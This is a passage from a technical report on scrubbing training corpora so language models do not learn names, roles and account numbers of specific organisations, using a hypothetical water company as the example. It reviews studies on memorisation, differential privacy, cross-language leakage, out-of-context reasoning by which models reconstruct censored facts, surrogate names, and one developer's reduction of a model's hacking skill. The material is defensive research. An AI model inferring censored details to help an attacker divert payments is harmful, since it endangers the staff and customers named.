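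*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper from the same team, shows that changing four tokens in a 100-token passage can defeat the rule. Changing four tokens at random barely affected memorisation, lowering the score on the membership test from 0.90 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing one token in each quarter of the passage, which leaves no unbroken run of 50 tokens, gave similar results.

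Repair notices from Alder Water would fit this pattern. The date and street change each time, but the template and the signature of Maria Tench, the Quarry Road manager, stay the same. Each notice would strengthen the model's memory of the fixed part, which links Tench to the station.

When Shilov and colleagues had three language models reword the passages, each paraphrase contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. The effect was strongest where the paraphrase kept most of the original wording, so they concluded that the models mainly memorised words rather than meanings. This offers limited reassurance, because the test measured memory of a particular passage, and a model can name the manager of Quarry Road without being able to reproduce any sentence that identifies them.

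Larger models may also depend less on wording. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared how 1,000 documents and their altered or translated versions would change a model's weights. In weak models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as the language. In more capable models, a document and its translation pushed the weights in similar directions, so texts with the same meaning acted increasingly like exact duplicates. The experiment did not measure recall of facts. Still, Shilov and colleagues say that they may have understated the role of meaning because they used small models and limited training, so their low figures for paraphrases may not hold for a frontier model.

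Developers can also remove documents with similar meanings. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes an existing method that represents each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The method groups similar embeddings into clusters and removes near-duplicates from each cluster. It could remove a reworded press release, but it wouldn't remove a job advertisement, a planning objection and a court report that all mention Tench as the manager of Quarry Road, because their overall subjects differ.

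### How recall grows with the number of documents

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated how quickly recall improves as the amount of training text on a topic grows. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored their accuracy. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. For 16 models of known size, this formula explained 60% of the variation in the scores:

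quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights in the model and S is the number of published works on the topic. The fitted constants are α, β and γ, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of S, going from 10 works to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In straight-line fits to the scores, ten times as many works raised quality by about 0.08, and ten times as many weights raised it by about 0.22 within the Llama family. If facts about firms behave similarly, removing 90% of the documents about a firm would reduce recall only modestly, and a model ten times larger could more than offset that reduction. The comparison is rough because S is a stand-in for the amount of training text on a topic, and a topic with more works also has more references to remember.

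A model's knowledge of an entity under one name can depend partly on mentions under other names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same entity, such as "NYT" and "The New York Times". Accuracy rose with the frequency of the name used, and often also with the entity's total frequency under all its names. Mentions of "AWL" that an alias search misses could therefore help a model answer questions about "Alder Water".

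However, models only partly connect different names for the same entity. In a preliminary test on a 12-billion-weight model, changing the name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of pairs. Sometimes the model failed with the standard name and succeeded with another. A developer testing a filtered model should therefore ask about each firm under all its known names.

Gottesman and colleagues report that how often a fact appears in the training data cannot by itself explain which facts a model learns and forgets, and suggest that when it appears may also matter. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that there may be no clear moment at which a model has learned a fact, and instead measures recall as a function of how often the model has encountered it.

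### Scrubbing and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect the finished model. In practice, the training program caps each document's influence on the weights and adds random noise to the updates. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two corpora D and D′ that differ by one document and any set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

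A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without a repair notice has a 1% chance of naming Tench as the manager, a model trained with the notice has at most a 7.4% chance. The version of the guarantee that developers use also adds a small number, δ, to this upper limit.

In an early study, Lukas and colleagues compared differential privacy with scrubbing. They fine-tuned (further trained) existing GPT-2 models, the largest with about 1.6 billion weights, on European human rights cases, emails from the energy company Enron, and reviews of healthcare providers. They trained some models with no defence, some with differential privacy at ε = 8, and some on scrubbed text, in which taggers had masked 21 types of personal detail.

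The researchers then tried three attacks. In extraction, they generated text and collected the personal details in it. Reconstruction meant filling in a masked name from the words around it, and inference meant choosing the right name from a list of 100. The results for a model with 774 million weights, fine-tuned on the human rights cases, were:

| Attack | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing |
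|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Masked names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Right name chosen from 100 | 70% | 8% | 1% |

Organisation names are more relevant here. The attack extracted 16.3% of them from an undefended model and 4.1% from one trained with differential privacy.

The zero leakage scores for scrubbing are too favourable because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to mask details and to count leaks. A name that the taggers missed could stay in the training text and leak without affecting the score. They conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage. They also excluded any detail that the public GPT-2 model could already produce. This was sensible for studying private data, but it makes the results weak evidence about well-known firms.

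In these tests, details that appeared twice as often leaked about twice as often, so leakage rose much less steeply with repetition than Kandpal and colleagues had found. Lukas and colleagues point out that they studied personal details in fine-tuned models, whereas the earlier work covered arbitrary passages in models trained from scratch. When they used differential privacy, they never saw a detail leak if it had appeared only once.

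### One firm in a thousand documents

The guarantee covers one document at a time, and a firm appears in many. Let D₀ be a corpus in which k documents mention Alder Water. Remove those documents one by one to get D₁, D₂ and so on, until Dₖ contains none. Each corpus differs from the next by one document, so the definition applies at every step. With δ left out for simplicity, chaining the steps gives

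Pr[M(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ O] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ O] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ O]

A guarantee of ε per document is therefore only a guarantee of kε for a firm that appears in k documents. With ε = 2 and 1,000 documents, the factor e^(kε) is e^2000, a number with 869 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, this guarantees nothing in practice. Far fewer documents can remove the protection. If a model trained on no documents about Alder Water would have a 1% chance of naming Tench, the limit on that chance rises to about 55% with two documents and above 100% with three. δ weakens the guarantee further because it also accumulates at each step.

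To guarantee ε = 2 for the whole firm, the developer would need ε = 0.002 for each document, which requires far more noise. The developer would also have to know how many documents mention each firm. Lukas and colleagues say that such groups and their sizes are not always known in advance, and that planning for the worst case makes a model much less useful. They mention a variant that protects only text containing sensitive information, but the developer must find that text first.

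The bound is an upper limit, so a useless guarantee doesn't mean the model will leak. At ε = 8, the limit for even a single document is a factor of about 3,000, yet measured leakage fell sharply in the experiments above. Differential privacy may make it harder for the model to recall a firm in practice, but the developer would have to test for this. Deduplication helps by reducing k, and Kandpal and colleagues consider it necessary even with differential privacy, but it reduces k very little when a thousand documents are all different.

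Another obstacle is that retraining a large language model with differential privacy takes massive computing resources, as Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) wrote in *LLM-PBE*. They found the method more promising for fine-tuning, but most facts about a water company would enter the model during pretraining.

### Email addresses that resurface

Removing some particulars can change what a model reveals about others. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus into Wikipedia text, using each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the result. They saved the model after every tenth of the training, gave each saved version 25,000 short prompts taken at random from web pages, and searched its output for the addresses. They also tracked memorisation in models with up to 8 billion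 weights and in text from congressional hearings.

Some addresses appeared in the model's output soon after it trained on them, and some of these later disappeared. Others appeared only after the model trained on more text with similar addresses. Borkar and colleagues call this delayed appearance assisted memorisation. It accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments and, late in training, was more common than immediate memorisation.

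Two tests suggest that the later text was responsible. For four of these addresses, the researchers repeated the relevant stretch of training seven times each with different text. The models output the addresses in only about 36% of the trials, so further training alone was usually not enough. The researchers then removed the later text that contained names from the addresses and retrained the models. Of the 177 addresses that had appeared through assisted memorisation, 167 no longer did. In the same way, training on the address of another Maria at Alder Water could lead a model to output Maria Tench's.

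A second set of experiments measured the effect of adding more addresses. The researchers built ten datasets, starting with a tenth of the addresses and adding another tenth each time, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. When the models chose each token at random from the 40 most likely options, the one trained on half the addresses produced 57 of them and the one trained on all of them produced 283. Every dataset included the addresses from the first, but the last model produced about 7.5 times as many of those addresses as the first model did. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses produced more of the addresses that both models were trained on.

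Finally, the researchers deleted every address that a model had produced, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that had not come out before, and more kept appearing until the fourth round of deletion, after which the prompts produced none. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained on unchanged data exposed fewer new addresses, so chance variation between training runs does not explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses had already been easier for the original model to predict than those that never came out, which suggests they had been close to extraction from the start.

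These results are less contradictory than they look, because a filter's effect can depend on how much it removes. Removing most of Alder Water's staff addresses should make the remaining ones harder to extract, since each has fewer similar addresses to reinforce it. Removing only a few may mainly change which addresses can be extracted. So a developer who tests a model, deletes whatever it leaks and trains a new one has to test the new model too.

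It is unclear how far this applies to a frontier model. A single address is a much smaller share of a pretraining corpus with trillions of tokens than of a small fine-tuning dataset, so similar addresses might not be enough to make the model reproduce it. But assisted memorisation was less prominent in the smaller GPT-2 models, so it could be stronger in models far larger than any in the study.

The data also limit the conclusions. Email addresses often combine a first name, a surname and a shared domain, so they have many fragments in common. Borkar and colleagues did not test card numbers or street addresses, and a fact such as who approves repairs at Quarry Road has no fixed wording. The models may also have seen some of the email addresses before the experiment, because many developers appear to have trained on the Enron emails, according to Li and colleagues. Borkar and colleagues checked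 that the original models did not produce the addresses in response to the same prompts, but their results show that a model can have seen an address without producing it in such a test.

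## Deleting passages about an entity, and what the remaining text still teaches

Deduplication and differential privacy do little to keep a model from learning a fact that many documents state in different words. A developer who has found those documents can take the blunter approach of deleting the text about the entity. It is hard to decide how much to delete around each mention, because a small deletion leaves clues about the entity in the remaining text, while a large one also removes general knowledge.

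### From single words to whole websites

The smallest deletion removes only the tokens that a detector has marked. In the Alder Water passage, this would leave "who manages the station, approves repairs there" without the name of the person it describes. The text still teaches that the station's manager approves repairs, but the sentence is ungrammatical, and a corpus full of such sentences is poor material for learning a language.

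Developers can avoid the breakage by keeping the names in the text but skipping them when the training program adjusts the weights, as some do with repeated passages. This protects very little, because the model is not trained to produce "Tench" but still uses the name to predict the words that follow, so it can learn that Tench manages the station. Models trained on a fact in only one order often can't produce it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. Such a model might be unable to name the manager of Quarry Road but still describe Tench's job to anyone who supplies her name.

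Deleting whole sentences removes the passage's first two and keeps the two about demand and pressure, so the lesson that a station manager can approve repairs is lost along with the names. In longer documents, the bigger problem is the text that remains. An annual report refers to the company as "we" on most pages, so a filter that deletes only the sentences containing "Alder Water" would leave much of the report in place.

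Deleting whole documents also removes sentences that refer to the entity only as "we" or by another pronoun. O'Brien and colleagues did this in their biology experiment. It suits documents that are mostly about the unwanted subject, but not those that mention it in passing. If a regulator's 20,000-word report on leakage names Alder Water in ten sentences of 25 words each, deleting those sentences removes 250 words, or just over 1% of the report, while deleting the document removes all of the report's information about leaks.

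The largest unit a developer can remove is an entire source, such as a website. OpenAI already excludes sites that aggregate personal data, and a developer could likewise skip Alder Water's site and the portal where it publishes tenders. This doesn't depend on detecting names, so it also removes the names and account numbers that a detector would have missed. But it doesn't remove the same facts from the local newspaper or from copies of the site elsewhere.

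A filter could combine these cuts by skipping sources that are mainly about protected entities, dropping any other document that names one in more than a fifth of its sentences, and deleting only the sentences that name one from the rest. The right threshold depends on how much a model can learn from the remaining text.

### Removing 437 subjects from a Persian corpus

The Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, published in September 2026, measures this for sentences. Romina Oji and four colleagues at Linköping University were studying which facts a model carries over from English. To make sure it could not have learned the same facts from Persian text, they needed a way to remove facts from a corpus and a way to check that they were gone.

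Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton. The 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations, covered 437 different subjects. Of these facts, 386 concerned subjects known around the world and 114 concerned subjects from the Persian-speaking world. The model had 572 million weights. It learned first from English text and some code, then from a Persian web corpus of 60.5 billion tokens, with some English mixed in so that it would not forget English.

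The researchers removed the facts from the Persian corpus in three ways and trained a separate model on each result. The mildest version deleted every sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. A stricter version deleted every sentence that named the subject. The last version replaced every sentence that named the subject with a neutral one, drawn from a pool of 100 for each type of subject, so that the name still appeared but the model learned nothing about it. For the control corpus, the researchers deleted a similar amount of text by removing random sentences, but left all the facts in.

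The search used lists of name variants, so that "Picasso" counted as well as "Pablo Picasso", and similar lists for objects. In Persian, five ways to write "physics" and two forms of Einstein's name made ten pairs to look for. Where a question had several true answers, the researchers listed them all, because deleting only the sentences that link Stephen Hawking to cosmology would have left those that link him to physics.

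The researchers gave each model five possible answers and counted the one it assigned the highest probability, averaged over five wordings, as its answer. In the hard version, the wrong answers resembled the right one. For a capital city, they included the country's other largest cities, and for an Iranian's birthplace, they were other major Iranian cities. In the easy version, the researchers drew the wrong answers at random from other facts of the same kind. Random guessing would score 20%, but the English model with no Persian training scored somewhat higher, so its scores are the practical baseline.

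| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct, hard choices | Correct, easy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences joining subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| With neutral sentences in their place | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Without random other sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
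| No Persian training | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |

On the hard choices, the model trained on the complete corpus scored 20.6 points above the floor. Deleting the sentences that joined subject and object removed about a third of that gain, and deleting every sentence that named the subject removed about two-thirds. Random deletion did not lower the score, so these losses come from the missing facts rather than the smaller corpus.

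The neutral sentences lowered accuracy further, which is odd because the model had lost the same facts but kept the names. Oji and colleagues suggest that repeating a name in uninformative sentences may have weakened what the model had learned about it from English, or that the repetition itself did damage. The result is weak evidence, because the order reversed when they worded the test as questions and answers. The model with the neutral sentences then scored 2.9 points higher on the hard choices.

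### Leaks between sentences and between languages

The mildest deletion failed because documents spread a fact over several sentences. In "Einstein emigrated in 1933. He died in Princeton", neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton", so the filter keeps them. To check that the model was learning from such text and not just recalling facts it had learned in English, the researchers looked at the facts that each model got wrong in English. The model got 30.1% of these right in Persian with the mildest deletion and 24.4% when every sentence naming the subject was removed, which is about the same as the model with no Persian training.

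That comparison is between roughly 71 right answers out of 236 and 59 out of 242, a difference that chance could produce. The drop in the overall score, from 40.0% to 32.4%, is 38 facts out of 500 and supports the same conclusion. A filter for Alder Water should therefore delete more than the sentences that state a protected fact. If it deletes "Tench manages Quarry Road" but keeps "Tench met residents on Tuesday. She told them that repairs at the station would start in May", the model can still connect Tench to Quarry Road.

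Deleting every sentence that names the subject also leaves "He died in Princeton" in the corpus, but without any indication of who "he" was. The floor-level score suggests that this small model could not connect such sentences to a name, but a more capable model might infer whom they describe.

Some knowledge also transferred from English. Of the facts the strictly filtered model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 27.5% for the model never trained on Persian. Transfer depended on how often the subject appeared in the English corpus. The rate stayed near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Half of the Persian-related subjects had 284 English mentions or fewer, and the rate for facts about them was 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for the world-famous ones.

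A developer who filters only the English part of a corpus should worry most about multinational institutions. If a bank appears in thousands of Spanish and Chinese articles, the model could still give information about it in English. It probably couldn't do so for Alder Water, which has perhaps a handful of mentions in other languages.

The leak could be larger between languages that share a script, or in a larger model. Persian and English names have no written form in common, and Oji and colleagues say that languages with a shared script need their own test. "Alder Water" looks the same in a French article as in an English one, which would help a model connect the two but would also help a string search find the French article. Earlier work that Oji and colleagues cite found that larger models know more facts but are not much better at carrying them between languages, while Kazdan and colleagues'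 results on translated documents suggest that size does help. Until someone repeats the Persian experiment with a large model, it is safer to filter every language in which the entity appears.

### What a name gives away

Even the strictly filtered model scored ten points higher on the easy choices than on the hard ones. Its training data had no Persian sentences about the subjects, so much of the difference must come from guessing. A person with a Persian name is more likely to have been born in Shiraz than in Toronto, so a model can pick Shiraz without any information about that person. Among the facts the model could recall in English, it scored higher on Persian-related subjects than on famous ones when the choices were easy (55.2% against 48.7%), but lower when they were hard.

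No deletion can stop a model from guessing facts about an entity from its name. From the words "Alder Water" in a question, a model can infer a water company in an English-speaking country, then use general knowledge to add pumps, a regulator and customers who pay bills. A developer who tests a filter with easy questions would therefore wrongly conclude that the model still knows a lot about the company. A test of what the filter removed needs wrong answers that are as plausible as the right one. Correct guesses still count when measuring what an attacker could do, because they are as useful to the attacker as remembered facts.

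The questions also have to cover facts that the unfiltered model learned. Removing the sentences about the subjects reduced accuracy on which country a capital belongs to from 96% to 48%. It did not reduce accuracy on places of death, because the model had not learned those even from the complete corpus. A developer who tested only facts like these would find that the filtered model did not know them and might wrongly credit the filter.

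### The price of deleting a famous name

Removing 437 subjects deleted 8.5% of the Persian text, an average of about 12 million tokens per subject, though the amount varied widely between subjects. Oji and colleagues replaced a few extremely common subjects they had originally considered, because removing Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone would have deleted about 6% of the corpus.

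Deleting every sentence that names an obscure entity removes almost nothing by comparison. If 200 sentences of 30 tokens each name the Quarry Road pumping station, deleting them removes 6,000 tokens, about one ten-millionth of a corpus that size. Sentence deletion is therefore practical for a long list of small utilities and minor officials. It is much less practical for national banks and large manufacturers, which appear in so much text about economics and engineering that deleting every mention would damage the knowledge the proposal is supposed to keep.

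### Facts that no document states

A corpus can imply a fact that no passage in it states. A planning notice might place a pumping station 400 metres upstream of a footbridge, and an angling guide might place the same footbridge two kilometres below a weir. Neither document names a company or gives an address, but together they nearly determine the station's location.

In a test of out-of-context reasoning, researchers train a model on many documents whose content depends on a hidden value that none of them states. Then, without showing it the documents again, they ask the model questions it can answer only if it has worked out the value.

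*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The training text had stated the relevant fact, so the model only had to act on it.

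Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in *Connecting the Dots*. They asked whether a model could reconstruct a dangerous fact that a developer had censored, using implicit evidence in the remaining documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, on five tasks.

In the best-known task, the researchers gave five large cities code names such as City 50337 and trained the model on their distances and directions from other cities. One example put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. A person with a globe could find the city by drawing circles. The distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney, a second distance gives a circle that crosses the first at two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. But each statement was a separate training example, so the model never had the distances together. The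 researchers also used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not match a figure it had memorised.

One of the five hidden cities, City 50337, was Paris. After about 5,000 examples for each city, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over the five. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked what people commonly eat in the city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it assigned a 57% probability to the right answer.

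Two of the other tasks used arithmetic. In one, the model saw inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names and then had to write out their definitions. It could do this for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although it had seen only the forward direction. The reversal curse did not apply, perhaps because the model already knew how to invert a function. In a harder variant, two unnamed functions produced the outputs.

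In another task, the model saw single flips of biased coins and had to estimate how often each coin landed heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of documents contains the answer. The estimates were inaccurate but tended in the right direction. From the probabilities the models gave, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. In the last task, the model saw whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even and had to recover the individual digits. GPT-3.5 put 80% of its probability on the right values.

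A model might give some of these answers by luck, since x + 14 is a reasonable guess for any unknown function. Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different function. A model picking at random from the 19 definitions would be right one time in 19, and the trained models did better than this kind of baseline on every task.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, without training the model on them or letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed on the locations, the coins and the odd-or-even sums. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden values during training, rather than by recalling and combining examples when questioned.

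Models had trouble with functions that both multiplied and added, and when they had to chain two hidden functions, they beat the baseline by only 6%. With two unnamed functions, they did better than chance but poorly in absolute terms. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and both models are now far behind the frontier.

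### Later tests with newer models

Work in 2025 extended the idea to facts about the model itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes a study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices that followed one pattern, such as always taking the risky option. The training data contained only the choices, but in some cases the models could afterwards report the pattern and described themselves as risky.

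In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reused Pangolin with GPT-4o, a newer model than those in the 2024 study. They trained it on 300 questions and answers that described three fictional chatbots but included no examples of them talking. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the model sample conversations in one of the three styles, presented the replies as its own, and asked for its name and how it behaved.

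GPT-4o named Pangolin after reading German replies, but it did not reliably name the other two. It was less likely to name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. It was better at describing the behaviour than at giving the name, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three names. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained models in stages on answers with increasing numbers of words that began with vowels. The model that had earlier read about Axolotl adopted this pattern more strongly than one that had not.

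A filter could face a similar problem. Suppose a corpus keeps one description of how an unnamed utility runs its pumps, and the model later sees a log from a real station. Imran and colleagues' result suggests that the model would connect the two if the utility's habit were as conspicuous as answering in German, but would often miss the connection if the habit were subtle. Their task was easier than the one in *Connecting the Dots* in one way, because the training text described the chatbots openly. In all of these experiments, researchers wrote or generated the training data for the purpose.

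### From coded cities to a filtered corpus

A filtered pretraining corpus differs from these tasks in several ways, most of which make filtering more effective. Every relevant example about the hidden city contained the label "City 50337", which linked the distances that belonged together. If a developer deletes the name of a pumping station, the planning notice and the angling guide have only the footbridge in common. The task with two unnamed functions shows that a model can still learn something without a label, but does much worse. Replacing each name with its own code, used consistently throughout the corpus, would restore the label.

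GPT-3.5 had also already learned where Paris is and what people eat there during pretraining, so it only had to identify which city fitted the distances. A model that has never read about Alder Water has no such knowledge to draw on. It could still learn something new about the company, just as GPT-3.5 learned the coins' previously unknown biases. From several hundred invoices without names, it might learn that a certain kind of repair needs a second signature above £5,000, even if no invoice states the rule. But it would associate the rule with an unnamed company or with water companies in general.

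The amount of evidence may also differ. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples in a uniform format, in a dataset that contained little else, while a minor pumping station might have a few dozen hints in a corpus of several trillion tokens. Treutlein and colleagues did not try to find the smallest number of examples that works. They suggest that ordinary text could make the task harder because so much of it is irrelevant, but that its variety might also help.

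The researchers did not let the model reason in writing before it answered, whereas current models routinely work through a problem at length, which gives them an advantage. A model that reasons this way need not have solved the puzzle during training. If it has learned the contents of the planning notice and the angling guide separately, it can write down both distances and do the geometry when asked.

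Out-of-context reasoning is therefore a good reason to test filtering on the model in question rather than dismiss it. The most direct test would be to scatter hints about invented companies through a pretraining corpus, leave out the facts the hints imply, and then ask the trained model for those facts. For half of the companies, the hints should contradict one another so that they imply nothing. Correct answers about that half would be guesses, so the difference in accuracy between the halves would measure how much the model had inferred.

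How much the remaining text reveals also depends on the kind of fact deleted. Hints can reveal a location, a spending limit or a daily routine, because those affect many other things that people write down. Hints can hardly reveal account number 4471-0932, because nothing about the company's pumps, prices or staff depends on those digits. If the filter removes every copy of the number, the rest of the corpus contains no evidence of it.

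### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of a skill

Filtering out a skill is different from filtering out an entity. A case from October 2026 involves Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run them. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it tried to make the model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the exercises for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, but kept the general coding material.

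Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training. The company traced this to security material in the general text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final exercises, and to security tasks among those exercises.

Moonshot measured the filter's effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without it. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing with the usual defences switched on. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version on 81.0%.

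The share of tasks that defeated the model thus doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but it remained very capable at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3%. The unfiltered version had gained about 57 points over K3, and the filter prevented only about a sixth of that gain. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so the filter put K3.1 Pro behind a competitor it would otherwise have beaten. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the frontier of hacking ability with an open release, and the company never promised that the model would be harmless.

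The comparison probably understates what a thorough filter could do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, and Maier places the removal in the later stages, so what K3 learned about security in its original pretraining presumably stayed in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered biology from the beginning, got a much larger effect. Counting success within three attempts can also hide a loss of reliability, because a model can fail twice and still pass.

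Even a better filter would leave the model with the skills that hacking depends on. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, keep track of what is in memory and find out why something crashed. Ordinary debugging teaches all of this, and Moonshot wanted to keep it. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever works, so practising on general programming tasks improves these abilities even if nobody shows the model an attack. Deleting the documents about hacking removes some known techniques but leaves the model able to rediscover others.

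A model cannot rediscover a particular in this way. Even one that understands banking perfectly is hardly closer to knowing an eight-digit account number. Practice doesn't help either, unless the model can test guesses on a real payment system. The modest result for Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence against removing particulars. The Persian experiment is stronger evidence. Its filter removed specific facts, and the model lost most of its advantage on them.

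Many facts about an institution fall between these extremes, however. A model can infer that Quarry Road has a manager from the text the developer keeps, just as it can learn a skill from that text. General knowledge doesn't predict Tench's name or the account number. An attacker needs both kinds of fact to divert a payment, and deletion can withhold only the second kind. That may be enough to stop a model that has no other source from helping, so a developer with limited resources should concentrate on deleting the names, numbers and links that can't be guessed from the rest of the corpus.

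## Training on text with the names replaced

Deleting the sentences that name Alder Water also deletes the lesson that a station manager can approve repairs. A developer can keep the sentences and their lesson by replacing each name instead. What the model still learns about the company then depends on the replacement.

### Five versions of the same passage

The table shows the start of the Alder Water passage under five schemes.

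| Replacement | Resulting text | Links that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Bare mask | XXXX supplies the town from its XXXX. XXXX, who manages the station, approves repairs there, and XXXX pays the contractors from account XXXX. | Only those that the grammar makes clear |
| Broader category | A water company supplies the town from its pumping station. An employee, who manages the station, approves repairs there, and a water company pays the contractors from a bank account. | The same, plus the kind of thing each name stood for |
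| Placeholder, numbered afresh in each document | ORG1 supplies the town from its FACILITY1. PERSON1, who manages the station, approves repairs there, and ORG1 pays the contractors from account ACCOUNT1. | All links within the document, none between documents |
| Permanent code | ORG-58213 supplies the town from its FACILITY-20946. PERSON-77105, who manages the station, approves repairs there, and ORG-58213 pays the contractors from account ACCOUNT-31882. | All links, within and between documents |
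| Surrogate | Birch Utilities supplies the town from its Mill Lane pumping station. Daniel Roach, who manages the station, approves repairs there, and Birch Utilities pays the contractors from account 8820-1657. | Depends on how often the software picks a new surrogate |

If a bare mask or a broader category replaces each name, a reader can tell that the station's manager approves repairs, but not that the supplier also pays the contractors. Numbered placeholders keep that link because ORG1 refers to the same firm throughout a document. ORG1 may refer to a different firm in another document, though, and people's labels change in the same way. If a separate council notice reports that Maria Tench apologised for a burst main, the model can't connect the apology with the station's manager. A permanent code preserves links both within and between documents. A surrogate works like a placeholder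 if the software picks a new one for each document, and like a permanent code if Alder Water always becomes Birch Utilities.

Losing these links makes a text harder to reason about. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini long multi-step reasoning problems with the names replaced. It scored 70% with numbered placeholders, 58% with broader categories and 52% with a bare mask. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because software can turn ORG1 in an answer back into a name but can't do the same with a mask. The experiment tested reading rather than training, but a model trained on masked text has to learn from text that is missing the same links.

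### How a permanent code builds a profile

If 1,000 documents about Alder Water all use ORG-58213 in place of its name, the model learns about ORG-58213 from the repetition much as it would have learned about Alder Water. A few stray sentences could still link the code to the name, for instance if a detector misses the old name in "ORG-58213, which traded as Alder Water until 2019". A user could also describe the company in a prompt and ask which code fits. An attacker who has the code can then use it to retrieve everything the model learned about the company.

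A permanent code also gives the model the kind of label that let GPT-3.5 identify the coded cities. Numbering placeholders afresh in each document removes that label, but the model can then no longer link ten years of annual reports to the same anonymous utility. It may therefore not learn general patterns that appear only over time, such as what happens to leakage after a company postpones repairs.

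### Surrogates and the names a detector missed

A name that the detector missed stands out in masked text, but among surrogates it looks like one more invented name. Privacy researchers call this hiding in plain sight, and most of the evidence for it comes from medical records. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, asked five people to look for leaks in Dutch hospital reports after software had inserted surrogates. The reports still contained 21 real identifiers that could be scored. No reader found more than three of them, and at most 8.3% of the items each reader flagged were real.

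Software is better than people at telling leaked identifiers from surrogates. Carrell, Cronkite and Li (2019), in *The machine giveth and the machine taketh away*, simulated a "parrot attack", in which the attacker imitates the detector that cleaned the text to find identifiers it missed. The attack found 211 of 310 leaked identifiers but also flagged 191 surrogates, so just over half of its guesses were right.

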